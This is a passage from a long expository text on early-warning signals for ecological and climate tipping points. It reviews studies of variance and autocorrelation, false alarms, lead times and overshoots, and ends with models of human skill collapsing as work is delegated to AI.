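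The team compared each record with 1,000 surrogates made in each of three ways: by shuffling the deviations, by preserving their mix of fast and slow fluctuations, and by simulating a process with the same constant autocorrelation. Chance was a very unlikely explanation for the three highest tau values among the detailed records, which each had more than 450 data points, but it was a real possibility for about half of the eight cases. The North African record had only about 30 points before the shift, almost a century apart, which may be too coarse to capture the interaction between vegetation and monsoon that supposedly drove the change.

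Taken together, the eight results had a probability of 0.003 of arising by chance, whichever kind of surrogate the team used. This is good evidence that something other than chance was at work in at least some of the records. But a few strong cases can produce a low combined probability, so some of the eight shifts may have given no warning. The team chose the shifts without first checking which ones showed slowing down. However, every record ended in a shift, so the study doesn't show how often autocorrelation rises for thousands of years without a shift following.

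Dakos and colleagues also ran their method on three climate models that they pushed slowly across a known tipping point. Autocorrelation rose in all three, with a tau of 0.87 to 0.91, which supports their reading of the ancient records. But they doubted that the method would work for every part of today's climate. The driver is changing too fast for ice caps and the deep ocean, the problem that Lohmann raised, so slowing down may not show up in them within a century. Simulations in *No warning for slow transitions*, by van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), support this. In a model of overharvesting, the procedure detected a significant trend in about nine out of ten runs when the system responded quickly, but only about four out of ten when it responded five times more slowly.

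## False alarms and missing alarms

Rising variance and autocorrelation warn of a tipping point only under certain conditions. The driver has to change slowly compared with the system's recovery. The system has to tip because its stable state disappears, not because a shock pushes it out. Nothing else can be changing the size or pattern of the fluctuations, and the measured variable has to be one that recovers more slowly as the tipping point approaches. Dai's team could meet most of these conditions with yeast, but they can't be controlled in an ocean. When a condition fails, these signals may appear with no tipping point ahead, or the system may tip without them.

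### Slow systems under fast pressure

The slow systems that van der Bolt and colleagues simulated mostly collapsed without a significant trend, even though each record contained 2,500 evenly spaced measurements. The team also varied the speed of the driver while keeping the system the same. Every run with the slowest driver gave a significant trend, but only 60–70% did when the driver was eight times as fast. Part of this drop occurred because a faster driver leaves fewer measurements before the collapse, but the signal was still harder to detect after the researchers accounted for this.

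The insurer would have the same trouble. Suppose its claims department makes up half of any chance loss of staff in 1.4 years, a recovery rate of about 0.5 a year. With ten years of records, the typical error in an estimate of the variance is 63%, so a 50% rise would be undetectable. To reduce the error to 25%, the company would need 64 years of records with the pressure on the department unchanged throughout.

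A warning signal can also arrive after the driver has crossed the threshold. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann ran 10,000 simulations of a system whose driver moves steadily past its tipping point. Variance and autocorrelation rose sharply just before the system moved to its new state, but by then the driver had long since passed the critical value. Such a late warning is useful only if someone can reverse the driver fast enough. The rise is also clear only in the average of thousands of runs. Someone monitoring a real system has a single record and must first subtract an unknown trend, which removes part of the signal too.

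If a system changes slowly enough, people may not notice that it has tipped. Van der Bolt and colleagues mention fragmented forests in England that had still not settled into their new state after 1,000 years. For most of that time, an observer could easily have thought the forests were stable.

### Tipping by chance

During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed in abrupt jumps called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, examined a detailed ice-core record and found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of the jumps. They concluded that random fluctuations had pushed the climate from its cold state into its warm one. The timing is consistent with this, because the next jump didn't become more likely as time passed since the last one. If they are right, nobody could have predicted these jumps until they were about to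 happen.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen argue that a warning requires both rising autocorrelation and rising variance. When the recovery rate halves, the variance must double unless the random shocks weaken. Dakos and colleagues had found rising autocorrelation before eight ancient climate shifts, but in some of those cases the variance apparently did not rise. Ditlevsen and Johnsen object that this would fit an approaching tipping point only if the shocks had weakened just enough to offset the expected rise in variance. Their objection weakens the best historical evidence for the method, though nobody knows whether the shocks stayed constant.

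Tipping caused by the speed of a change is a problem for the same reason. In O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's model of grazing animals, the large-herd state never disappeared, so the herd could die out without nearing the kind of threshold the signals detect. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) leave out both routes because they think the signals can't anticipate either.

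### Watching the wrong variable

A lake, an ocean or a company has many variables, and only some of them slow down noticeably before a tipping point. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen showed that when a measurement mixes a variable that slows down with others that don't, its variance is the sum of a growing part and a constant part. Very close to the tipping point the growing part always dominates, but farther away the constant part can hide it.

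Suppose an ecologist estimates the phosphorus in Martin's lake (the one with b = 0.8) from satellite images. At low inflow, only a tenth of the variance in her data comes from phosphorus, and the rest comes from clouds and wind. For the total variance to rise by 50%, the phosphorus part has to grow sixfold, which happens at an inflow of 0.508. Someone who measured phosphorus directly would see a 50% rise at 0.474. The farms add 0.01 at a time. At 0.50 her variance is up by only 16%, and the next step, to 0.51, tips the lake, so she never gets an alarm.

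Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also show that an observer who ignores the extra fluctuations will overestimate how far the system is from tipping. They conclude that the absence of a signal is no evidence of safety. This weakens the argument about the ice-age jumps, from a paper that Peter Ditlevsen also co-wrote, because a climate approaching a tipping point might have shown no signal in the one variable that the ice core recorded.

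The volume of water that the Atlantic overturning circulation carries is the natural measure of its strength, but according to Lohmann, it gives no signal before a collapse in several models. When researchers searched a simulated collapse for regions and variables with rising variability, they found about as many in which variability fell.

### Signals with no tipping point ahead

In *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) varied how much vegetation the land could support in a standard grazing model. With a high limit, the vegetation collapses at a tipping point as grazing increases. With a medium limit it declines sharply but without a jump, and with a low limit it declines smoothly and can recover along the same path. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the smooth one. They also rose before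 a population's gradual decline to zero.

Martin's lake with b = 3 has no tipping point. Yet as the inflow rises to 2.47, the mud releases more and more phosphorus, which lowers the recovery rate from 3 to 0.97 and triples the variance. The variance falls again as the inflow rises further. In the lake with b = 0.8, the variance triples only when the inflow is within 2% of the tipping point. An ecologist therefore can't tell from a tripled variance alone whether a lake is near a tipping point or has none.

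Variance and autocorrelation can rise for reasons unrelated to how quickly a system recovers. Rietkerk and colleagues generated random series and changed only how they were recorded. Variance rose when measurements became more frequent over time and the gaps were filled by interpolation, and autocorrelation rose when a growing number of series were averaged. Real ocean records have both features, because people took measurements from a few ships in the nineteenth century and now use thousands of instruments. One widely used ocean dataset fills empty areas with average values for 1971–2000, so variability there can increase just because measurements began.

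A single event can have a similar effect. Rietkerk and colleagues looked at a climate simulation for the years 1120 to 1270, which include the huge eruption of the Samalas volcano in 1257. When they tested each location separately, the variance rose significantly over 24% of the Earth's surface and the autocorrelation over 20%. But neighbouring places have similar weather, and once they allowed for that, the overall pattern was no longer significant.

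### Lohmann's catch-22

Early-warning signals are attractive because they are generic. In theory, the same two trends appear before a lake turns murky and before an ice sheet collapses, so people can monitor either one without a good model of it. Lohmann argues that this leads to a catch-22.

Suppose a researcher finds rising variance in ocean data. She first has to show that slower recovery caused it, rather than better instruments or a change in the weather. If she succeeds, she knows that something in the ocean has become less stable, but she can't tell from the signal whether a major current is about to stop or a small region is about to change slightly. To find out, she needs a detailed model of the ocean's possible states, which the signal was supposed to replace. If she can't show that slower recovery is the cause, she can try other variables, but the more she tries, the more likely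 she is to find a trend by chance. She can also check whether models show the same trend, but then she is relying on models again.

She could instead use a model to find out which variable slows down, then look for that slowing in the data. But she may not have a long enough record of that variable, and the real ocean may have a different weak point from the model's. If many models show the same statistical pattern before a collapse, she can look for that pattern. But it could be any pattern, so critical slowing down would no longer have a special role.

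Lohmann calls this view deliberately pessimistic, and it doesn't apply equally to every system. The yeast researchers had mapped the stable and critical densities themselves, so they knew what the signal meant. The catch-22 is worst for systems that people understand poorly and can't experiment on, which are also the systems where a generic warning would be most valuable.

### A test on beehives

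Honey bees keep their hive at about 35°C in summer, so a weakening colony might lose control of its temperature before it collapses. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from ten hives in northern Italy. Five were infested with the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor*, and the beekeepers left them untreated. They treated the other five, four kilometres away in the same climate, against mites. Sensors recorded each hive's temperature every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Four of the five infested colonies collapsed, and all the treated ones survived.

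The researchers calculated the indicators using only the data available up to each date, as a beekeeper would have to. They then scored how well each indicator separated collapsing colonies from surviving ones, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 no better than chance.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Measurements every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
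| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, but they often rose in healthy hives too. Someone who looked only at the infested hives might have reported a success. Average temperature did best, but it was still not good. Proverbio and colleagues set its alarm level afterwards, choosing the value that worked best on these same hives. With the 20-minute data, the alarm went off in all ten hives. With the daily data, it went off in all five healthy hives and missed two of the four that collapsed.

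Short records are part of the explanation. When the team simulated a colony in which more and more foraging bees die, recovery slowed as the colony approached collapse, but the trends became significant only with about 1,600 days of data. One-year records gave no lasting signal, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. Temperature is also a poor stand-in for the number of bees, since some colonies shrank for weeks while their hives stayed warm. Some indicators also jumped when somebody adjusted the sensors at the end of September.

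Ten hives are too few to estimate these scores precisely, and a larger study could change their order. But the study includes colonies that survived, a comparison the ancient climate records could not provide. *Proverbio and colleagues* also cite other disappointing results, including a 2023 study of lake data by O'Brien and others and a 2026 study by Drake and Rohani that found no evidence of critical slowing down before measles outbreaks in the United States. The Peter Lake experiment was more encouraging, but its conditions were close to ideal.

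### How often an alarm is right

A study may show that most collapses follow a warning signal, but someone monitoring a system needs to know how often a signal leads to a collapse. Rietkerk and colleagues illustrate the common mistake of confusing the two with a car alarm. The alarm nearly always goes off when a burglar breaks the window, but passing lorries and thunder set it off too, so most alarms may not mean a burglary.

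The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common approaching tipping points are. Suppose a government monitors 1,000 lakes and 50 of them (5%) are about to tip. Its test detects 42% of these, the figure van der Bolt and colleagues found for autocorrelation in slow systems. It gives a false alarm for 2.5% of the others, the rate of chance errors their significance test allows. The test then gives 21 correct alarms and about 24 false ones, so about 47% of its alarms are correct. It misses the other 29 lakes that are about to tip.

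The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Share of lakes about to tip | Share of these that the test catches | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 15% |
| 5% | 42% | 47% |
| 5% | 90% | 65% |
| 20% | 42% | 81% |

A false-alarm rate of 2.5% is also optimistic, because it counts only chance trends. Suppose that another 100 of the 1,000 lakes are heading for a smooth, reversible change and give the same signals as often as the lakes that are about to tip. That would add about 40 false alarms, so only a quarter of all alarms would be correct.

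Rietkerk and colleagues gave a similar example using a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. They supposed that someone had observed a rather weak upward trend, with a Kendall's tau of 0.3. The trend was significant by the usual test, with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. But the model produced such a trend about five times as often when no tipping point was approaching as when one was. If experts had also thought beforehand that a tipping point was half as likely as a smooth change, the probability of a tipping point would be 8.7%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone who read "significant at 5%" as a 95% chance of collapse could overestimate the risk by a factor of eleven.

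Requiring a stronger trend before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but means missing more collapses. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends that researchers simulate both a stable system and a deteriorating one, fitted to the same data, and report both error rates. It also explains that the problem of false alarms went unnoticed for so long because researchers had mostly tested the signals on systems they already knew were approaching a transition, and such systems can't produce false alarms.

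### The dispute over the Atlantic

In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen warned that the Atlantic overturning circulation would probably collapse around the middle of this century, with a range of 2025 to 2095. They used a long record of sea surface temperatures in place of direct measurements of the current. They fitted a simple equation with a tipping point to this record and extended the trend until the circulation's stable state disappeared.

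Experts were immediately divided in reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain. One critic said the model was heavily oversimplified and the data were far too uncertain to predict even the decade. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf was more favourable and noted that earlier studies using other methods and data had pointed to a similar conclusion.

Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) gave the fullest reply a year later in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*. They assumed for the sake of argument that the circulation has a tipping point and is approaching it, but argued that nobody could still work out the date. The result depends on the model, on which temperatures are used as a proxy for the current, and on how the dataset's makers filled its gaps. According to ScienceBlog, other data and methods gave dates from 2050 to 8065.

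Such a range is less surprising after Martin's lake, where a trend measured too far from the tipping point gave the wrong answer. A researcher who doesn't know where the tipping point is can't check whether her measurements are close enough to it. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) adds that even a very good fit over a long period doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. The paper also examines what happens when one slow system tips and pushes a faster one past its own tipping point. Someone monitoring the faster system may then get a warning only once the slow one has started to collapse, even if the original pressure built up gradually.

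The argument continued in 2026. In April, *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential collapse* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026) repeated the case against the 2023 estimate. In September, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen still recommended their 2023 statistical approach in their work on systems with many variables, because it uses more of the data than variance and autocorrelation do. That may be a reason to prefer it to those simple indicators, but it doesn't answer the objection that the equation and the data may be wrong.

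Most specialists now seem to agree with the critics. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June workshop of 61 experts. Participants broadly agreed that signals such as critical slowing down are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false positives. They also agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, and that the direct measurements so far, which cover about 20 years, are too short a record to detect this. They disagreed about whether it has weakened since the industrial period began.

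The 2023 estimate may also have tried to answer too simple a question. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, used a model in which the circulation can shut down one region at a time, and found it hard to tell from the signals whether a partial or a full collapse would follow. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean* (2026) describes research from Utrecht University suggesting that the speed of warming may determine whether the circulation survives. If so, there may be no fixed temperature to extrapolate to.

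None of this makes a collapse less likely. The critics reject the date, and a range that extends to 8065 still includes 2050.

### What the signals can still do

Early-warning signals can be useful even if they can't predict when a system will tip. Kéfi and colleagues argue that slower recovery means a system has become more sensitive to disturbance. That is worth knowing even if no tipping point exists. The lake with b = 3 won't jump when its variance triples, but it will take longer to recover from a storm. Kéfi and colleagues treat the indicators as relative measures, which make sense only against a baseline. Veraart's team likewise suggested ranking similar systems by how fast they recover. A government with money to restore 50 of its 1,000 lakes could reasonably start with those that recover most slowly.

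An alarm that is often wrong can still be worth acting on. In the example with 1,000 lakes, an alarm raises the probability that a lake is about to tip from 5% to 47%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 3%. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million, it is worth taking whenever the probability of tipping is above 10%. The government should then act on every alarm, even if only a quarter of them are right. Proverbio and colleagues likewise argue that a doubtful warning a month early may be useful to beekeepers if it leads them to take preventive action. The argument fails when the precaution costs nearly as much as the disaster.

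Lohmann accepts the signals as one of several lines of evidence. A researcher would first use realistic models to find a variable that slows down before a collapse, check that the slowing makes physical sense, and confirm that the models have a large tipping point rather than a series of small ones. If long and reliable observations of that variable then showed the signal, it would count as evidence that the real system was approaching a tipping point. This standard is reasonable, but it means the signals can't provide a warning without an understanding of the system.

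Ranking also requires similar systems to compare, which is possible for shallow lakes, since there are thousands of them, but not for the Atlantic. Someone monitoring a unique system has to compare it with its own past, and can easily mistake a change in how it was measured for a change in the system.

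## Whether a warning leaves enough time to turn back

An early-warning signal is useful only if people still have time to act on it. Somebody has to notice the signal, the people in charge have to decide what to do, and their measures then need time to work. Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the point of no return, and it has to be longer than all these delays together:

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect.

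The available time starts when the signal becomes strong enough to detect, even if nobody is looking. The point of no return in this formula assumes that measures work immediately, whereas the 2035 date for climate policy already allows for the decades that an energy transition takes. With a date like that, including the time measures need to take effect would count it twice.

Suppose one of the insurer's forty assessors leaves every three months. The company needs at least fourteen to rebuild the department within five years, and the number drops to thirteen in month 81. The managers have agreed to raise pay when fewer than twenty assessors are left, which happens in month 63, so the lead time is 18 months. But they count the assessors only once a year, so up to twelve months can pass before they notice. The board then takes six months to approve the rise, which takes another three months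 to stop people leaving. In the worst case these delays total 21 months, and the warning comes too late.

The managers could act when fewer than 22 assessors are left, which would give them 24 months. Or they could count every three months, which costs almost nothing and cuts the longest possible delay to 12 months. Neither change would be enough if assessors began to leave at a rate of one a month, because the fall from 19 assessors to 13 would then take only six months and the board would be as slow as before.

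### A fishery with two causes of collapse

In 2009 the ecologists Reinette Biggs and Stephen Carpenter and the economist William Brock examined whether early-warning signals come soon enough to be useful. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink*, nobody had answered this before.

In one model of a lake, anglers catch large predatory fish, which eat smaller fish that feed on plankton. The small fish also eat the predators' young. As long as there are many predators, they keep the number of small fish low, and enough of their young survive. If the predators become scarce, the small fish multiply and eat most of the young, so the predators stay scarce. The lake therefore has two stable states. *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* explains that the model grew out of a series of experiments on whole lakes.

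This lake can shift from one state to the other if anglers take too many adult predators, or if people build along the shore and clear away the fallen trees in shallow water where the young fish hide. A government can stop the fishing almost at once, but it can restore the shore only gradually.

Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports how late people could act and still prevent a permanent change in the lake. If angling caused the shift, cutting the harvest could still work ten years after the shift began. If building on the shore caused it, restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift. Most of this 55-year difference came from how fast people could reverse each cause.

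The indicators, such as variance, rose sharply only once the shift was under way. That was early enough to avert a shift caused by angling if managers acted very quickly, but decades too late to avert one caused by building on the shore. Biggs concluded that the existing indicators might be useful only when people can change the driver rapidly.

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock advised researchers to look for critical levels of an indicator instead of waiting for it to change. Researchers who wait for a trend have to see enough of the rise to tell it from chance, and most of the rise comes late. If they set a level in advance, they can act on the first measurement that crosses it. Ideally, according to the abstract on the Landscape Partnership website, the level would correspond to the point where the ecosystem switches from one stable state to another. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock proposed a new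 indicator for this purpose, the spectral density ratio, which compares the strength of slow fluctuations with that of fast ones. Slow fluctuations become stronger relative to fast ones as a system loses its ability to recover.

This advice is good but hard to follow in a poorly understood system. If the farms around Martin's lake with b = 0.8 add 0.01 to their inflow each year, a manager who waits for a 50% rise in variance has three years left. She would have eleven if she acted when the recovery rate fell from 0.80 to 0.73. But she would need to know the lake's equation to choose that level, and she would have to detect a very small drop.

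### Phosphorus from a pipe and from fields

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, estimated how much warning a lake's managers would get before a regime shift and how much they would need. They simulated a lake using values measured at Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. In some simulations the extra phosphorus came from a factory pipe, and in others from fertilised fields. A factory can shut off its pipe, but soil stores phosphorus and keeps releasing it into the lake long after farmers stop adding more.

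The researchers also varied how quickly managers acted. The fastest began cutting the input immediately and ended it within two years. The slowest waited ten years, then took another fifty to halve it.

| Source of phosphorus | Warning from the best indicators | Warning needed by the fastest manager | Warning needed by the slowest manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pipe | up to 40 years | at most 30 years | 30 years |
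| Fertilised fields | up to 5 years | at least 35 years | at least 70 years |

When the phosphorus came from the pipe, the warning left even the slowest manager more than enough time to turn back. Runoff from the fields was harder to stop, and the warning for it came at least thirty years too late for every manager. This was partly because rain washes a different amount of phosphorus off the land each year. These natural swings grew as the farms used more fertiliser, and they hid the signal.

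The warning times depend on how many mistakes a manager will accept. Contamin and Ellison counted an alarm that came too late as five times as bad as one that came unnecessarily early, and they looked for indicators with a weighted error below 30%. A more sensitive indicator would warn sooner but would also give more false alarms. The warning time that sensitivity can add is also limited. In the simulations with fields, the release of phosphorus from the mud reached 1% of its maximum only 22 years before the lake turned murky. The fastest manager needed 35 years, so she would have had to notice the release while it was still well below 1%.

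Acting too late to prevent a shift can still shorten it. In the same simulations, the earlier the managers stepped in, the sooner the lake recovered. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Time is of essence when restoring ecosystems* (2020) describes a similar result by Romina Martin (not the Martin of the lake equation) and two colleagues. Their simulated lake receives sewage from 100 houses, and the municipality must get the owners to upgrade their systems. If the policy took effect five years after the lake had passed its tipping point, restoration took nearly forty years. A late start did less harm if the owners then upgraded quickly. When upgrading cost the owners a lot and brought them little benefit, enforcement by the municipality finished the job sooner than pressure from neighbours, even though enforcement began later.

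### An algal bloom that researchers stopped

A team led by the environmental scientist Michael Pace returned to Peter Lake, where Carpenter's team had added the bass, to test whether people can act on a warning in time. This time the researchers tried to cause an algal bloom. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) describes the experiment. From 1 June 2015 the team added phosphorus and nitrogen to the water every day, while sensors recorded the algae every five minutes. Paul Lake was again the undisturbed reference. On 29 June the warning signals, including a rise in autocorrelation, crossed limits that the team had set beforehand, and the team stopped adding nutrients.

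The algae soon declined until Peter Lake resembled the lake without added nutrients. A third lake, which the team kept fertilising, developed a large bloom. Pace said in the University of Virginia's announcement (2017) that the warning had come more than two weeks before the bloom.

Two weeks were enough because the other delays were close to zero. The sensors reported continuously, so the researchers noticed the signal almost as soon as it appeared. They had already decided what to do when it crossed the limit, and they could end the nutrient supply by no longer adding nutrients. They also knew that nutrients feed algae, so they didn't have to find out what the signal meant, and they could rule out the weather by comparing the lake with Paul Lake. If a council had needed to vote first, or if the phosphorus had come from fields, the same warning would have come too late. Pace limited the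 conclusion to cases where people can cut nutrients or treat the algae rapidly, and said it would be better to keep nutrients low from the start.

Managers could probably manage with less data than the team collected. When Batt and colleagues repeated the analysis with the measurements combined over longer intervals, autocorrelation rose in much the same way. But the experiment covers one summer and one treated lake. The large bloom occurred in a different lake, so it shows only roughly what would have happened in Peter Lake. An algal bloom may also be easier to reverse than a murky state that the mud sustains by itself.

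### Borrowed time

In the fishery, a cut in the harvest could still work ten years after the shift had begun, because a system takes time to reach its new state after the old one disappears. Hughes, Linares and colleagues (2013) argued in *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts* that many ecosystems change so slowly after passing a tipping point that people miss the change or deny it. Until the new state has established itself, people can still turn back, and Hughes and colleagues call this interval borrowed time.

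Martin's equation gives the time left to turn back. Suppose the farms around the lake with b = 0.8 raise the inflow from 0.50 to 0.51, which is enough to tip the lake, when the phosphorus in the water is at 0.68. The lake will clear again if they return to 0.50 before the phosphorus in the water reaches 0.79, which takes about 70 units of time at an inflow of 0.51.

For the first 35 of those units, the phosphorus rises only to 0.74, an increase about twice as large as the one after the previous, harmless step. Anyone who measured the water during this time would find the lake slightly less clear and might reasonably expect it to settle, as it had after every earlier step. The slow response gives the farmers a long time to undo their mistake, but it also makes the mistake hard to notice.

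A larger step leaves much less time to turn back. If the farms go straight from 0.50 to 0.52, they have about 8.5 units of time to return to 0.50. If they go straight to 0.55, they have about 2.6. A small excess is therefore easier to correct than a large one, though it is also harder to notice.

According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of the field, conventional monitoring has usually detected damage only after an ecosystem crossed a threshold, when recovery is often slow, expensive or no longer feasible. Slow systems also tend to give weak statistical signals. A manager who can't rely on those signals can still compare the driver with the best estimate of its critical value. In a slow system such as a lake, the driver crosses that value long before the system looks any different, so this comparison can give a warning while there may still be time to turn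 back.

### How far and how long an overshoot can go

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, worked out when a driver can exceed its critical value for a while without tipping the system. They considered a temperature that rises above the threshold, peaks, and comes back down to a stable level below it. If the overshoot is shaped like a symmetrical arch, the system does not tip as long as

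x < 16τ²/t².

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, and x is the height of the overshoot divided by the distance between the threshold and the final level. The system's time scale, τ, is the time it takes to recover from a small disturbance once the temperature has reached its final level. If the threshold is 4°C and the temperature settles at 1.5°C, the distance is 2.5°C. An overshoot of 1°C then gives x = 0.4 and can safely last about 6.3τ, while one of 2°C gives x = 0.8 and can last about 4.5τ. Doubling the height shortens the safe time by less than a third, but doubling the time cuts the safe height to a quarter.

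Researchers can estimate the recovery time τ from autocorrelation, the same statistic they use as a warning. A long recovery time gives people more time to act when the system is slow even far from any threshold, as an ocean current is, but not when the system is slow because it is about to tip, as a lake may be. The formula avoids confusing the two cases by using the recovery time at the final, safer temperature.

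Ritchie and colleagues compared two overshoots in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation with a threshold of 4°C. In the first, the temperature exceeded the threshold by only 1°C but took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the circulation collapsed. In the second, the temperature exceeded the threshold by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, and the circulation recovered after weakening a great deal.

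Whether a lower, longer overshoot is safer than a higher, shorter one can depend on which part of the climate is at risk. In one scenario, warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to return to 1.5°C. The model's ice cap disappeared, but its Amazon forest survived because the temperature never reached the forest's threshold. In another, warming peaked at 5°C and returned within 120 years. The ice cap survived because it melts slowly, but the forest died back. Fast systems therefore limit how high the temperature can safely peak, and slow ones limit what temperature is safe in the long run. For the forest and the Indian monsoon, a safe overshoot could last only decades, or even years.

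Global Tipping Points' *Prevention as a governance goal* (2023) gives a much less hopeful account, describing change in most tipping systems as "effectively unstoppable" once they reach a tipping point, even if temperatures later come back down. It therefore separates realised change, which has already happened, from committed change, which is still to come. The disagreement is partly about timing. Ritchie's team assumed that the temperature falls below the threshold while the system is still close enough to its old state to return. If the temperature falls later, or not far enough, the pessimistic account is correct.

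The pessimists may also be right in practice about cases where rescue is possible in theory. Ritchie and colleagues concede that available technology may be unable to lower the temperature as fast as some of their scenarios require. They used very simple models with assumed thresholds and treated each part of the climate separately, although the collapse of one part might lower the threshold of another. No one can check the safe times against experience either. Lohmann points out that researchers can't easily test methods for predicting man-made climate tipping points on earlier cases, and the same problem applies to overshoots.

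In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, who co-wrote the study, took the result to mean that slowing and reversing climate change is always worthwhile, even after a threshold has been crossed. Steven Lade, who studies resilience, feared that people would conclude they could wait a century or more. Cox's reading is the better guide for someone who has already crossed a threshold. Lade's worry matters more before the crossing, because anyone who plans to cross and then turn back is relying on estimates of where the threshold is, how fast the system changes and how fast they will reverse course, and an error in any of these could leave no time to turn back.

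An ecosystem's size is an unreliable guide to how much time there will be to act. *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems* warns that the largest ecosystems could collapse within years or decades, faster than their apparent stability may suggest. Small ecosystems leave relatively little time, so managers should plan in advance.

The insurer may have some borrowed time as well. Once fewer than fourteen assessors are left, it can't rebuild the department in five years from its remaining staff. For a while, though, it might persuade retired assessors to come back and teach, as Ford did with some of its former engineers. During those years the AI system keeps settling claims and the company's results look normal, so the managers have little reason to ask the retired assessors back.

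## Models of a threshold in human dependence on AI

Martin had an equation for a lake, so she could calculate when its manager would run out of options. In 2026 several researchers proposed similar equations for people who hand work to AI. The most explicit are in *The enrichment paradox*, by the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han of Kyungpook National University in South Korea. In their model, human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of a human expert's capability.

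### Two equations for skill and delegation

The model follows two quantities, both between 0 and 1. H is human skill, with 1 meaning full competence, and D is delegation. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term is learning. People learn only from the share of the work they still do, 1 − D, and they learn faster when they have some skill to build on. Learning slows as skill gets close to 1. The small constant ε, normally 0.01, allows people to start learning again even with no skill. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The baseline values are α = 0.05 and β = 0.03 per time step.

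Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

K is AI capability, on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, and also when other people delegate. The term δD represents this second effect. In the baseline, γ and δ are both 0.5.

The feedback is reinforcing, because delegation lowers skill and lower skill makes the AI look better by comparison. As long as K is below 1, the system has two stable states. In the first, people have full skill and delegate nothing, and in the second they have no skill left and delegate everything. At K = 1 the first state becomes unstable, and only the second remains stable.

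Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people who followed these rules with some random variation. At the start, the people had an average skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work. After 200 steps, average skill was still above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. Skill fell most steeply at roughly the threshold of 0.85.

### Where the figure of 0.85 comes from

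The collapse comes at 0.85, even though the equations keep the full-skill state stable up to K = 1. Park, Kim and Han attribute the difference to random variation, which pushes people out of the full-skill state before it disappears. But their supplementary material also reports a threshold near 0.85 for the equations without random variation.

The starting point can explain how that happens. When γ and δ are equal, delegation falls only if

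H > K + D,

so people have to outperform the AI by more than the share of work they have already handed over. At K = 0.85, a society that delegates a tenth of its work needs a skill above 0.95. With that much delegation, however, learning and forgetting balance at a skill of about 0.93. Delegation therefore never stops growing, and skill collapses without any bad luck.

The threshold of 0.85 depends on how skilled people were and how much they had delegated when the simulation began, as well as on AI. A society that starts with a skill of 0.8 and 10% of its work delegated keeps its skill at K = 0.7 but loses it at K = 0.8. One that starts with a skill of 0.95 and only 2% delegated keeps its skill even at K = 0.95. These calculations leave out the range of tasks that AI can do, which the simulations include but which appears in neither equation.

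Huang and Vishnoi (2026) proved something similar for a more carefully built model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. A learner does many comparable tasks and delegates more whenever the AI's results are better than her own. Her skill grows with practice and decays without it. For every level of AI skill between 0 and 1, the learner ends up either highly skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant. A curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, and it shifts as AI improves.

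For a learner who is exactly as skilled as the AI, the critical share of delegated work is

p = (1 − a)/(1 + (Δ − 1)a),

where a is the AI's skill and Δ is the strength of decay compared with learning. With Δ = 2, she can delegate up to a third of her work if the AI's skill is 0.5, but only about 5% if it is 0.9. Beginners can afford to delegate least. For any starting point, some level of AI skill puts the learner exactly on the boundary, so each person has a threshold but no single number applies to everyone.

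Huang and Vishnoi show that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI can do better with it at first and still end up worse than if she had never used it, so her results at work are not a reliable warning of the later loss. In their calculations, the period of apparent gains can become much longer as AI gets better. The same two outcomes appeared when they let the AI's quality vary between tasks or let people misjudge it. They also appeared when people could learn by studying the AI's answers, although the reliant learner then kept some skill.

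### The evidence from school tests

Park, Kim and Han tested their model on PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. They used mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, 102 data points in all. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation.

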